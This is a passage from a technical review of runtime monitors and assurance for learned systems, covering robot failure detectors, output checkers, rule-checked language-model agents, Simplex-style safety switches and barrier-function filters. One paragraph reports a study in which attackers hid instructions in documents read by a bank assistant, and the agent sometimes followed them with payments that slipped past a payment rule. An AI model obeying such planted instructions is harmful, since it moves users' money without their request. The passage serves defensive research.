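A detector's usefulness depends on its alarms at a fixed threshold. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) tested a very simple detector that measures how long the robot's hand has barely moved. They ran it with two VLA models on LIBERO-Plus, a set of simulated tasks with disturbances. The detector needs no training, only a threshold, which they set on separate runs to give 5% false alarms. Li, Fan and colleagues re-ran FIPER, a 2025 monitor for a broader class of learned robot controllers, on five tasks. FIPER combines how unfamiliar the images are with how much the sampled actions vary, and is calibrated only on successful runs. The table includes its results for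 pushing a T-shaped block, along with those of a clock that raises an alarm after a fixed time.

| Monitor | Task and controller | Failures detected | False alarms | Average first alarm in failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of movement | LIBERO-Plus, OpenVLA-OFT | 88% | 7% | 60% of the time limit |
| Lack of movement | LIBERO-Plus, π0.5 | 52% | 7% | 59% |
| FIPER | T-shaped block | 98% | 56% | about 32% |
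| Clock | T-shaped block | 100% | 6% | about 89% |

The clock does well because a successful run ends as soon as the robot finishes, while a failed one continues to the time limit. Any run that lasts long enough is therefore probably a failure. Li, Fan and colleagues confirmed this on 816 new runs with a VLA model called GR00T. The clock's balanced accuracy was 0.965 when successful runs stopped early, but fell to 0.5, which is chance level, when every run lasted equally long. The clock matched or beat FIPER's balanced accuracy on four of the five tasks, but never significantly beat FIPER on a measure that rewards early alarms.

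A detector can legitimately use elapsed time, but it is hardly worth using if it detects failures no better than elapsed time alone. In the LIBERO-Plus runs, where every failure was a timeout, Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues found that the movement counter's AUROC was 0.979 over full runs but 0.637 over an early part of each run. Li, Fan and colleagues also found that adding a camera-based detector to one that already used the arm's positions and actions raised AUROC by 0.0035 in 1,248 runs of equal length.

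An alarm can come before a run fails but too late for the robot to recover. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues restored the simulator to saved moments in each failed run and let the robot try again. Only 14 of 66 OpenVLA-OFT failures had any moment from which the robot had, by a cautious estimate, at least an even chance of succeeding. The last such moment came at a median of step 44 out of 220, while the movement counter's alarms came at step 133 on average. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) reports that OpenVLA's internal features can predict failure before an estimated point of no return. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026) reports a similar result but describes it only as a separation found in recorded runs, not as independent prediction. Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *ReAP*, try to gain time by forecasting the effect of a proposed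 action before the robot carries it out.

False alarms can also outweigh a detector's benefits. In the same OpenVLA-OFT test, about two-thirds of the movement counter's alarms were real. But if each alarm stops the robot and resets the task, Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculate that the monitor does more harm than good once more than 1% of successful runs trigger one. They assumed that a reset wastes as much time as ten typical successful runs take, but the monitor still did more harm than good when they reduced this to two. Failures in their test only wasted time, and many more false alarms would be acceptable for a robot that might injure someone.

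### New tasks

VLA models are meant to follow instructions they were not trained on, so their failure detectors have to cope with new tasks as well. Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026), in *FailureSpot*, set a harder test than Gu and colleagues by training on three LIBERO-10 tasks and testing on the other seven. People marked the moment of failure in a small share of the training runs (15%), which the detector selected as the ones it was least certain about. The AUROCs for telling failed runs from successful ones are:

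| Detector | VLA model and setting | Familiar tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | Average of four simulated tests | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| SAFE | π0-FAST, real arm | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| FailureSpot | π0, simulation | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| FailureSpot | π0-FAST, simulation | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| FailureSpot | OpenVLA, simulation | 0.51 | 0.50 |

In simulation, most of the ability to detect failures carries over to new tasks. On OpenVLA, however, FailureSpot has little ability to begin with. The version in the table does no better than guessing, and a second version scored 0.61 on familiar tasks and 0.56 on new ones. On the real arm, SAFE loses more than half of its advantage over guessing when the tasks are new. The real-arm test is one of the fairer ones, because successful and failed runs of the same task lasted equally long. Gu and colleagues suggest that the real tasks were more varied, so their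 failures had less in common. When Ma and colleagues retrained SAFE on only three simulated tasks, its AUROC on new ones was between 0.55 and 0.73, depending on the VLA model and detector version. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* reports a similar loss for simpler methods. With OpenVLA, the balanced accuracy of a nearest-neighbour detector fell from 0.76 on familiar tasks to 0.64 on new ones, and a detector using the Mahalanobis distance fell from 0.67 to 0.51.

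A signal of failure in one VLA model may not carry over to another. Before using human labels, Ma and colleagues trained their detector to treat inconsistent plans and unusually large movements as signs of failure. On new tasks, this version recognised failing moments with an AUROC of 0.73 for π0-FAST but only 0.31 for π0, far worse than guessing. π0 often fails by repeating the same unsuccessful grasp, which probably makes its plans look consistent. Adding human labels raised the AUROC for π0 to 0.91, and at the most accurate threshold the average alarm came before the average moment of failure.

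Thresholds carry over to new tasks less well than rankings do. Gu and colleagues calibrated SAFE's thresholds on familiar tasks and tested them on new ones, so the runs were not exchangeable and the conformal guarantee did not apply. On three of five benchmarks, SAFE raised more false alarms than the guarantee would have allowed. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues built a detector of the same type and set its threshold to give 5% false alarms. On tasks it had not been trained on, it raised false alarms in 26.5% of successful runs.

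## Checking a result without following how it was reached

Unfamiliar inputs and disagreement within an ensemble are only indirect signs that an output may be wrong. Sometimes an engineer can test the output itself. Finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some searching, but a single multiplication confirms that 83 and 97 are right, however they were found. Bloomfield and Rushby apply this reasoning to AI systems that produce plans, schedules, program code or physical designs. They argue that it does not matter how the system produced a result if a conventionally engineered and assured tool can verify it.

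An output y for an input x is checkable if there is a procedure C, independent of the component that produced y, such that

C(x, y) = accept ⟹ y has property P

where P is the property the output needs. The reverse need not hold: a check may reject some good outputs, at the price of false alarms. The definition also leaves open whether P is enough to prevent harm, which engineers have to establish separately.

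### How checkable different outputs are

| Output | Independent test | Checkable? | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-checked proof | A small program confirms every step | Fully | A statement that differs from the intended one |
| Planned path | Map, and limits of steering, tyres and brakes | Mostly | Objects missing from the world model |
| Runway corners | Known shape of the runway | Partly | Errors that fit a false position |
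| Object track | How far objects can move between pictures | Weakly | Steady errors, and objects never detected |
| Diagnosis or object label | None | No | Any plausible error |

In a proof assistant such as Lean, a program called the kernel checks that each step of a proof follows from the axioms and earlier steps. A language model may have found the proof after thousands of failed attempts, but the kernel checks only the finished proof. This check covers a single output, unlike a proof about the network itself.

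A planned path is checkable where it depends on physics and surveyed maps. A car that takes a bend of radius r at speed v needs a sideways acceleration of v²/r. At 20 m/s on a 40-metre radius, that comes to 10 m/s², more than ordinary tyres can usually provide, so a checker can reject the path without knowing how the planner chose it. Checking for collisions is harder, because it relies on the learned world model. (The next section covers checks that keep a vehicle inside a safe region.)

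A label such as "cyclist" contains almost nothing a checker can test, although general knowledge sometimes helps. In an example from Bloomfield and Rushby, a car on a motorway reports a bicycle that is really painted on the back of a truck, and a second program overrides the report because bicycles are not allowed on motorways. The rule would also override a correct report of a cyclist who had strayed onto the motorway.

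Checking tools, too, work only on a limited range of cases. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that an aerodynamic simulator might fail on an asymmetric aeroplane, and that there may be no reliable way to analyse a proposed strategy for a game or a real-world situation.

### Testing runway corners against the runway's shape

The integrity check for the runway camera uses the fact that a runway is a rigid object of known size. It has five steps:

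1. The network predicts the position of each of the four corners in the picture, with a standard deviation for each coordinate.
2. A conventional program finds the aircraft position and orientation that best explain the four predictions, giving less weight to uncertain ones.
3. The program calculates where the real corners would appear in a picture taken from there.
4. It divides each gap between a predicted and a calculated coordinate by the standard deviation, squares the results and adds them up.
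5. The monitor rejects the picture if the sum is above a threshold.

Four corners give eight coordinates, while position and orientation have only six unknowns. Two degrees of freedom are left over in which the predictions can contradict each other. If the errors follow the normal distributions that the network states, the probability that the sum s exceeds a threshold t is

P(s > t) = exp(−t/2)

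In *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026) allow one false alarm in 100,000 pictures, which puts the threshold at about 23. With a standard deviation of one pixel, the combined gap has to exceed about 4.8 pixels to raise an alarm.

*Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* describes a case where the network placed the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. No aircraft position fits both that far end and the correctly marked near end, so the gaps were large. When the researchers introduced the same error into all their validation pictures, the sums were clearly separated from the normal ones. They tested only this kind of error. The check also depends on the uncertainties the network outputs. If these are twice as large as they should be, an error has to be twice as large to trigger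 an alarm.

The check misses errors that are consistent with a false position. If all four corners shift by the same amount in the same direction, a slightly different camera angle explains the shift almost perfectly. Parallel runways could cause a worse error. Valentin and colleagues report that about 64% of the pictures in their dataset come from airports with parallel runways, and they had to paint a coloured mark on these pictures to show which runway was intended. If a network marked a neighbouring runway with the same dimensions, the geometry would fit, but the aircraft's estimated position would be off by the distance between the two runways. The fusion step that Klushyn and colleagues use might reveal this error, since a sideways offset of several hundred metres should clearly disagree with the other measurements.

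Errors in two corners can also pass the check. Three correct corners are just enough to determine the aircraft's position and orientation, so the fourth can be tested against them. If only two corners are correct, some combinations of errors in the other two match a false position exactly. The misplaced far end was also an error in two corners, so the check catches some such errors but is not guaranteed to catch them all.

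In aviation, an accepted position whose error exceeds the permitted limit is called hazardous misleading information. Bruvik and colleagues calculate how large an undetected error could plausibly be, which they call the protection level:

PL = g · λ + k · σ

Here σ is the ordinary uncertainty of the position in one direction, and k is the number of standard deviations allowed. λ measures the size of inconsistency that the test could still miss with a small, preset probability, and g is the position error per unit of inconsistency for the worst error in a single corner. If PL exceeds the permitted error, the system declares the camera unavailable.

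In a simulated approach at 2 kilometres from the runway, the protection level along the direction of flight was over 700 metres. It fell below 140 metres when other instruments supplied the aircraft's orientation. At 1 kilometre, marking thirty points on the runway instead of four reduced the level from over 400 metres to under 26. A picture with only the four corners marked can therefore pass the test and still be of little use for judging distance.

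Nobody has measured how often a corner fails, so these figures are based on an assumed probability of one in 10,000, with each corner failing independently. Two corners would then fail together in about six pictures in 100 million, which is negligible beside the permitted risk of one in 100,000. But if 1% of failures affected a second corner, double failures could account for as much as 40% of the permitted risk.

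### Testing objects for continuity over time

An object detector produces a new list of objects for each picture, but real objects do not jump. A tracker can therefore predict an object's next position from its last position x and velocity v:

predicted position = x + v · Δt

where Δt is the time between pictures. The tracker pairs the prediction with the nearest detection, and a monitor raises an alarm if the gap is too large, the object vanishes in plain view or its label changes. At ten pictures a second, a pedestrian walking at 1.5 m/s moves 15 centimetres between pictures. Two successive detections three metres apart would imply a speed of 30 m/s, so at least one of them must be wrong or belong to something else.

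A check that detections stay consistent from one picture to the next would have caught the changing labels in the Tempe crash. It cannot catch a pedestrian whom the detector misses in every picture, because there is no track to check. It also misses steady errors, such as a distance that is always 20% too long or a phantom object that stays in one place. It raises false alarms when a real object appears suddenly, such as a child running out from behind a parked van.

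*TRIM* (2026) monitors the detector's internal values over time, rather than its tracks, for signs of error. When set to catch 80% of errors, its best monitor had a false-alarm rate of 50%, compared with 54% for a matching monitor that used single images. When set to catch 99%, every version had a false-alarm rate above 90%. Using earlier images helped, but the false-alarm rates were still far too high for a car that has to brake at each alarm.

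Engineers can also check one output against another. A monitor in *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) compares a driving model's written reasoning with the path it plans. In a test set with nine unsafe paths, two agreed with the reasoning, so even a perfect monitor of this kind would have missed those two.

### Language-model agents behind a rules engine or solver

A software agent built on a language model acts by calling tools, for example to cancel a flight booking. Each call is a short structured command that a conventional program can check before it takes effect. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) checks both the agent's plan and its individual calls.

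A language model first drafts formal rules from the company's written policy, and people correct them clause by clause. One airline rule can be written as:

for every call c that cancels a reservation, there is an earlier call c′ that checked the same reservation and confirmed that no flight on it had been flown

For each task, the language model writes a plan as a graph of steps, tool calls and conditions. Dafny, a program verifier, then tries to prove that every call meets the tool's requirements, that the plan cannot get stuck and that every path through it obeys the policy. In one example, a plan looks up a reservation, confirms that the booking is less than 24 hours old and cancels it. The verifier rejects this plan because it never checks whether any of the flights have already been flown, and the model has to repair it.

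The agent may still deviate from the plan, and some plans are only partly verified when the allotted attempts run out. A monitor therefore checks each proposed call against the rules and the calls made so far, and blocks any call that breaks a rule. The agent can then use the plan to find another way to finish the task.

He and colleagues tested SOTERIA on 207 tasks with four language models. No run with SOTERIA broke a formal rule, while the best alternative reached 93% conformance. That is expected of a monitor that blocks every violation. The agents' success rate, on average 1.7 times that of the best alternatives, is more informative, because a monitor that only blocks calls can leave an agent unable to finish its task.

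The rules themselves can be faulty. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) used a language model to turn written policies into rules for checking tool calls, and found structural defects in 37% of the candidate rules for an airline. For example, the instruction to authenticate customers before any action became a rule that blocked every tool until authentication, including the tools needed to authenticate. Simple automatic checks repaired or removed such rules. The final rules cut the share of state-changing calls that violated the policy from 66.3% to 2.6%, although the agent also made fewer state-changing calls overall (116 instead of 353).

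In engineering, a physical simulation can check the output of learned components. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the company MSBAI that sets up airflow simulations. A language model translates the user's request into typed records with units, specialised networks propose settings, a rules engine checks them against hard limits and a validated solver runs the simulation. On 100 aircraft shapes new to the system, the share of simulations that settled on a stable answer (converged) rose from under 1% to 74%. In an earlier version, switching off the rules reduced the share of aircraft surface with an adequate computational mesh from 98% to 85%. The solver is also a useful check on the networks' confidence, since one network gave a 90% chance of success to a simulation that then diverged. But a simulation can converge even if the aircraft or flight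 conditions are not the ones the user intended.

### When the request was misunderstood

He and colleagues require a successful run both to obey the rules and to bring about the intended outcome, but their monitor enforces only the rules. Suppose a customer asks to cancel a reservation to Boston, and the agent instead cancels the customer's reservation to Denver. If the customer booked both within the past 24 hours and has flown neither, the cancellation satisfies every rule in the example.

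The same problem arises when a language model translates a planning problem into mathematics for a solver. *SemOPT* (2026) distinguishes syntactic errors, which make the code fail or the problem infeasible, from semantic errors, where the code returns an answer to a different problem. A solver exposes only syntactic errors. The survey *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026) reports that, in a test on composite problems, 91.1% of the formulations from an older model, DeepSeek-V3.2, were feasible but only 0.5% were correct.

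A program proved to meet its specification can still be wrong if the specification misstates the task. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026), an audit of specifications for verified programs in Lean, found such misstatements in 21 of 80 problems. In *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), a language model had to specify that two numbers share no factor greater than 1, but its specification required only that they not both be even. The pair 3 and 6 meets that requirement, so a verifier could approve a program that returns it.

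Several methods catch some of these mistakes. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) has a language model turn a formal requirement back into words and formalise those words again, then uses a solver to test whether the two formal versions are equivalent. This detects changes in meaning between the versions, but it may miss a misreading of the original request if the model repeats it consistently. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) tests formal statements on actual numbers and looks for theorems that hold only because their assumptions contradict each other. These tests found mistakes that every language-model judge had missed, though the tests can also contain errors. A person who knows what the request meant may still have to read the formal version.

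### Whether the checked property prevents harm

The case for checkable outputs assumes that the checker accepts only outputs with some property P, and that outputs with property P are harmless. Better verification tools help establish the first assumption but not the second.

*OptArgus* (2026) describes a power-dispatch problem in which the second premise fails. A program must set each generator's output to meet demand at the lowest total cost, but a language model writes "maximise" instead of "minimise". Suppose demand is 100 megawatts and either of two generators could supply all of it, one at $20 per megawatt-hour and the other at $80. The solver chooses the expensive one, at $8,000 an hour instead of $2,000. Supply matches demand, both generators stay within their limits, and the solver correctly reports that its solution is optimal for the problem as written.

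An engineer could add a check that the solution costs no more than a simple schedule that uses the cheapest generators first. That would catch this error, but only because someone had thought to check the cost. *ORPilot* (2026) considers using a second language model to judge whether a solution makes sense, but warns that the second model might reject a correct solution and cause the system to replace it with a wrong one.

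Yu and colleagues observed harmful outputs that passed every check. They tested their rules on a simulated bank assistant while attackers hid instructions in the documents it read. One rule allowed payments only to recipients whom the user had named or who appeared in the account's history. It blocked every payment to the attackers' account in 288 trials. In eight trials, however, the agent followed the hidden instruction to make a payment but sent the money to a recipient already in the history, so the rule allowed a payment that the user had not requested.

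*ToolGuardian* (2026) therefore describes such rules as an executable policy, not as proof that the policy is complete. The bank could close the gap by allowing payments only to recipients named in the request, but then the assistant could not carry out instructions such as "pay the bill, like last month". Even the existing rule blocked one legitimate payment, because the recipient's account number appeared only in the bill.

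## Keeping actions inside a proven safe region

A monitor for a moving machine has to step in while a safe action is still available. If it only rejects the next command to a car travelling at 15 m/s, the car keeps moving, and it may already be too late to avoid a crash.

Runtime assurance is a design that keeps a machine inside a proven safe region. Its best-known form is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). An unverified controller, which today may be a neural network, normally runs the machine. If the machine is about to leave the region where a simple, verified backup controller can keep it safe, a switch gives the backup control. Engineers have to verify only the backup and the switch, because the learned controller cannot cause an accident as long as the switch acts in time.

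This could make certification easier. Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023) explain in *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* that designers could hold the monitor to level A, the strictest in aviation, and the learned component only to level C, a level that the draft SAE and EUROCAE standard already covers. Designers could divide the levels between a backup and a learned component in the same way. But Fenn and colleagues warn that simple range checks may not be enough for the monitor, because an output within its normal range can still be unsafe in the current situation.

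### When the switch has to act

A system that simulates its learned controller a short time ahead, and switches to a backup if the simulated machine becomes unsafe, is not guaranteed to be safe. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) shows this with counterexamples. A car one metre from a wall and heading towards it at 15 m/s has not hit anything yet, but no controller can stop it in time. If the simulation covers only a fraction of a second, it may predict the crash too late for the backup to prevent it.

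The switch therefore needs a smaller set of states, from which the backup can always keep the machine safe. A set S is invariant under the backup if

x(0) ∈ S ⟹ x(t) ∈ S for all t ≥ 0

where x(t) is the state of the machine after the backup has been in control for a time t. If S contains only safe states, a machine that is in S when the backup takes over will never become unsafe. This gives the switching condition: the learned controller may keep control for another cycle only if the machine is certain to remain in S until the next check.

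For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, the state consists of the distance d to the obstacle and the speed v. The backup brakes with a constant deceleration a, so the braking distance is v²/2a. Let

h = d − v²/2a

While the car brakes, d shrinks at the rate v. The braking distance does too, since v falls at the rate a and v·a/a = v. So h stays constant, and a car that starts braking with h ≥ 0 stops h metres before the obstacle. The states with h ≥ 0 therefore form an invariant set.

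Real brakes respond with a delay, and a monitor checks only at intervals. Suppose the car is travelling at 15 m/s and can brake at 6 m/s², the brakes respond 0.3 seconds after the command, and the monitor runs every 0.1 seconds. Then

switching distance = v²/2a + 0.3·v + 0.1·v = 18.75 + 4.5 + 1.5 = 24.75 m

If the car is 24.8 metres away at a check, the learned controller can continue, because at the next check the car will be 23.3 metres away and will need 23.25 metres to stop. If it is 24.7 metres away, the backup has to take over at once.

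The calculation assumes that the car holds its speed until the brakes respond. If the learned controller could accelerate at 3 m/s² during those 0.4 seconds, the car would reach 16.2 m/s and the switching distance would grow to 28.1 metres. If a wet road halved the braking to 3 m/s², the distance would be 43.5 metres even without that acceleration. Engineers have to use the worst values they expect, so on a dry road the switch will usually act earlier than necessary.

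Even with exact values, this rule can be too cautious, because the switch brakes at 24.75 metres even if the learned controller was about to steer around the obstacle. Miller and colleagues therefore train the switch itself by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program learns from rewards and penalties. They penalise unsafe states so heavily that the best policy is safe whenever a safe policy exists. In most of their simulated scenarios, the trained switch let the untrusted controller run for longer than existing methods did.

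A trained switch must itself be verified, so Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning*, ruled out a neural network and trained a weighted sum of a few readable quantities, such as the aircraft's velocity, the wind and the direction of the nearest boundary. Their backup cuts a drone's motors and opens a parachute, so the switch can be used only once per flight. Training applies a penalty of 1 for leaving the permitted area and α for opening the parachute. Raising α reduces needless landings but increases the risk that the drone leaves the area.

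### Changing the command instead of replacing it

A switch discards the learned controller's command. A filter changes it as little as possible. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control*, describe a common version that chooses the command u closest to the desired one, u_des:

minimise ‖u − u_des‖² subject to dh/dt + γ·h ≥ 0

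Here h is a safety margin like the one in the braking example, and γ is a positive constant. The condition allows the margin to shrink, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero, so it never becomes negative. If there is always an available command that satisfies the condition, h is a control barrier function.

In the braking example, u is the car's acceleration, which is negative when it brakes. The margin changes at the rate −v − v·u/a, so the condition becomes

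u ≤ a·(γ·h/v − 1)

With γ = 1 per second, a speed of 15 m/s and no delays, the filter sets these limits:

| Distance to obstacle | Margin h | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 21.25 m | 2.5 m/s² |
| 33.75 m | 15 m | 0 |
| 30 m | 11.25 m | −1.5 m/s² |
| 18.75 m | 0 | −6 m/s² |

The filter passes on any command below the limit and replaces any higher one with the limit. If a learned controller tries to hold 15 m/s, the filter leaves its commands unchanged until 33.75 metres, then begins to slow the car gently. A switch without delays could wait until 18.75 metres but would then have to brake at full force. With γ = 3, the filter would start at 23.75 metres and slow the car more sharply.

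A shield applies a similar idea to machines with a finite list of states and actions. In each state, it allows only actions after which some strategy can still keep the machine safe. For example, a robot on a grid may not enter a corridor where a moving obstacle could trap it. To find the allowed actions, engineers solve a game in which the surroundings make the worst possible moves. Miller and colleagues point out that this requires a model of the machine and can take a lot of computation.

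Filters also have practical drawbacks. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes how small fluctuations near the boundary can turn the constraint on and off repeatedly. This chattering makes the machine jerk and wears out its actuators. The filter's calculation may also take too long or have no solution, for instance when two safety limits conflict.

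A switch needs less computation but gives up more performance, since the backup usually does the job poorly. It can also chatter if it returns control as soon as the machine is back inside the safe set. Engineers prevent this by requiring the machine to be well inside the set first, or by using a latched design, in which the backup keeps control until the machine meets a stated condition.

### A fighter jet and a delivery robot

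Hobbs and colleagues analysed the hazards of a hypothetical flight test in which a neural network would fly an aircraft into formation with a crewed leader. A filter would prevent collisions and keep the aircraft inside the test area. A safety pilot would be on board, and a separate monitor would shut off the experimental controls if the aircraft exceeded flight limits stricter than the aircraft's own.

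*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports flights of the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 fighter and one of the aircraft that Hobbs and colleagues considered. An AI pilot can fly the aircraft, but in these tests a human gave the commands, often after being told to try to break the limits. The flights therefore tested the monitor on a real aircraft, with a deliberately unsafe human pilot in place of a faulty network. A network might give faster or stranger commands than a person would.

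An invariant set for a fighter jet is hard to calculate in advance, since even the simplified model has eight variables. Singletary and colleagues start from a small set they assume is invariant, and the monitor enlarges it in flight by simulation. Their backup manoeuvre is a level 180-degree turn, and the small set contains the states in which the aircraft has completed the turn. The monitor repeatedly simulates the turn from the current state. If the simulated aircraft stays within every limit and completes the turn, the current state is recoverable. The smallest margin along the simulated path serves as h.

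The monitor then blends the two commands:

command = (1 − λ) · pilot's command + λ · backup's command, with λ = exp(−β · max(0, h))

where β is a positive constant. Far from any limit, λ is close to zero and the pilot has almost full control. At the boundary, λ is 1 and only the backup's command counts. Jäger and colleagues object that blended control is difficult to verify, because the two commands may cancel each other out. Singletary and colleagues prove that their blend keeps the aircraft inside the recoverable set, but the proof applies to the simplified model, which leaves out wind and treats the aircraft as a single point.

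Five flights in September 2024 covered 14 test points. The aircraft stayed between a floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700 feet while the pilot tried to fly through both. It also stayed behind a virtual fence while the pilot kept rolling towards it. The load on the pilot was supposed to stay between 0.2 and 4 g but overshot by fractions of a g. The monitor limited only the commanded load, and the aircraft's response was more complicated than the model assumed. When the pilot pushed against the altitude limits, the aircraft bobbed up and down as λ fluctuated. A stronger blend would have reduced this by taking more control away from the pilot. The monitor also started intervening quite far from the floor.

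Jäger and colleagues did test a learned controller, on a wheeled robot that had to stay within one metre of its path. Their backup is a conventional path-following program, and whether it can bring the robot back depends on how sharply the path bends. The region of positions and headings that is safe for every bend is small because it has to allow for sharp turns in both directions, so they calculated a separate region for each range of curvature. During operation, the monitor estimates the curvature of the path ahead and accepts only states that are safe for all the curvatures it expects there. This widens the safe region and adds little computation. The check took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, in a 50-millisecond control cycle.

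If the robot estimates the path's curvature by averaging over many points, it may underestimate a sharp bend and intervene too late. If it uses only a few points, noise causes false alarms.

Jäger and colleagues also gave the robot two backups, one that can recover from larger deviations and one that recovers faster. In simulation, they reversed the main controller's steering for three seconds and recorded how far the robot had drifted when the switch acted. The average was 0.44 metres with both backups, compared with 0.41 and 0.39 metres with each one alone, so the second backup gave the main controller only slightly more freedom.

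The simulation used the same equations as the safety calculation, and there it was enough to predict the robot's state one control cycle (0.05 seconds) ahead. In 4,000 runs, the robot never drifted more than 0.98 metres. The real robot needed a much longer prediction. The table adds up the tests on circular tracks of three curvatures, with either backup or both:

| Prediction | Interventions | Violations of the 1 m limit | Largest deviation |
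|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 48 | 27 | 11.4 m |
| 0.25 s | 58 | 36 | 2.3 m |
| 0.5 s | 129 | 3 | 1.1 m |
| 0.75 s | 70 | 0 | 0.7 m |

The equations leave out effects such as wheel slip and slow motors, and the longer prediction makes up for them by triggering the switch sooner. All three violations at 0.5 seconds occurred with both backups in use, when the faster one took over directly. The prediction time that worked came from trial and error, so the real robot's safety depends partly on experiment. Jäger and colleagues would like to replace this tuning with a proven bound.

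The learned controller was a neural network trained to imitate a human driver, with the prediction set to 0.6 seconds. In three runs on an urban track, the robot stayed within 0.41 metres of the path. Excluding the start and finish, the backup stepped in about once per run, for at most 1.05 seconds. With so few interventions, these runs are weak evidence of how the switch would handle a badly behaved network, and the tests with reversed steering are better evidence.

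### A proof about the wrong world

All these monitors got the machine's state from conventional measurements. The F-16 has instruments for altitude and load, and the robot used satellite positioning and motion sensors. A car's monitor also needs the distance to every obstacle, which usually comes from a learned detector. If that detector misses a pedestrian, the monitor cannot protect them.

Smaller errors can also cause a collision despite the proof. Suppose the detector in the braking example overestimates distances by 20%. When it reports 24.75 metres, the obstacle is only 20.6 metres away. The backup takes over immediately and brakes exactly as planned, but the car hits the obstacle at about 5.6 m/s because the proof assumes that the reported distance is correct.

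The main objection to runtime assurance in cars is that errors and uncertainty in perception carry over into the world model. Zheng and colleagues, who use Simplex as the runtime layer of their proposal, accept this. They want perception components to report "unknown" when their assumptions fail, so that the monitor does not treat a doubtful detection as fact. This does not help when a detector wrongly classifies a road as empty with high confidence.

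### Giving the monitor its own eyes

In *Perception Simplex*, Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) respond to this objection by giving the monitor a separate detector that uses no learning. They reason that avoiding a collision takes much less information than driving. The monitor has to detect where the road is blocked, but it doesn't have to distinguish a car from a cyclist. It can also ignore anything hidden behind another obstacle, since a vehicle that avoids the nearer one cannot hit the one behind. Underestimating a distance is safer than overestimating it, so only overestimates need a strict limit.

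Depth Clustering, an existing lidar algorithm, can be proven to detect some kinds of obstacle. A lidar sends out laser beams at a series of vertical angles, and the algorithm calculates the slope of the line between the points where vertically neighbouring beams land. On a flat road, the slope is 0°. If two neighbouring beams hit the upright back of a vehicle, the slope between those two points is 90°. The line from the last point on the road to the first point on the vehicle has some slope s. The slope therefore jumps from 0° to s and then from s to 90°, and at least one of these jumps must be 45° or more. The algorithm reports an obstacle at any jump above 10°, so it always detects an upright obstacle tall enough for two neighbouring beams to hit.

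Beams spread apart with distance, so the minimum height y of an obstacle that the algorithm is certain to detect grows with its distance x. Bansal and colleagues summarise this in a straight-line bound:

y ≥ k·x + b

where k and b depend on the lidar and how the car carries it. For the lidar in a public dataset from the self-driving company Waymo, the exact minimum was below half a metre at every distance up to 75 metres.

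The bound depends on several physical conditions. The beams must return from every solid surface, so very reflective, transparent or light-absorbing objects can invalidate the guarantee. The obstacle must be wide enough for a beam to hit it, which means 17 centimetres at 75 metres. At least one beam must reach the ground in front of the obstacle, so the car needs extra sensors for anything closer than about 7 metres. Haze can cut the lidar's range to a tenth.

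From the distance D at which detection is certain, less a safety margin, Bansal and colleagues calculate the highest speed at which the car can always stop:

v_safe = √((a·L)² + 2·a·D) − a·L

Here L is the total delay before braking starts. The formula is the switching distance from the braking example, solved for speed. With a = 6 m/s², L = 0.4 s and D = 24.75 m, it gives 15 m/s. In their simulation, the limit was 17.71 m/s, or about 64 km/h, with braking at 7.5 m/s² and a delay of only 0.01 seconds. That delay is optimistic, since Depth Clustering alone takes 0.04 seconds on a small onboard computer with a denser lidar. A delay of 0.4 seconds would lower the limit to about 15 m/s.

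While the car is driving, the monitor compares the obstacles found by Depth Clustering with those found by the learned detector. If the learned detector has missed one that the car might hit, the monitor brakes the car to a full stop. Below the speed limit, this guarantees that the car will not hit a stationary obstacle above the minimum height. The next section deals with situations where stopping is itself unsafe.

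Bansal and colleagues tested the detector on 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a collision risk, taken from 16 clear-weather scenes in the Waymo dataset. An automatic comparison counted 7,402 as detected. The researchers examined the other 163 by hand and attributed 153 to inaccurate labels and 10 to the algorithm splitting one vehicle in two, which left no real misses. Many of the labels mark the same obstacle in successive images, so the test covered far fewer than 7,565 separate cases. It also did not measure how often the detector reports obstacles that do not exist.

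They then ran 2,400 simulations with a stationary vehicle ahead, at various speeds and distances. When its learned detector missed the vehicle, the monitored car did as well as a car that braked immediately, provided it was below the safe speed. Above that speed, it crashed more often.

Perception Simplex would probably not have prevented the crash in Tempe, although Bansal and colleagues include it among the fatal crashes that motivated their work. Uber's software located the woman but mispredicted her path. Perception Simplex's monitor brakes only for obstacles that the learned detector misses, and Uber's had detected her. The guarantee also covers only obstacles that stand still or move away from the car, and she was crossing the road.

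### Letting learned outputs into the safety layer

Without lane information, the monitor in Perception Simplex may stop the car for an obstacle in the next lane. Lane detection could prevent this, but most cars use a learned lane detector, and safety standards rule out unverified information in a safety layer. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) work out when the safety layer can use such information without losing its guarantee.

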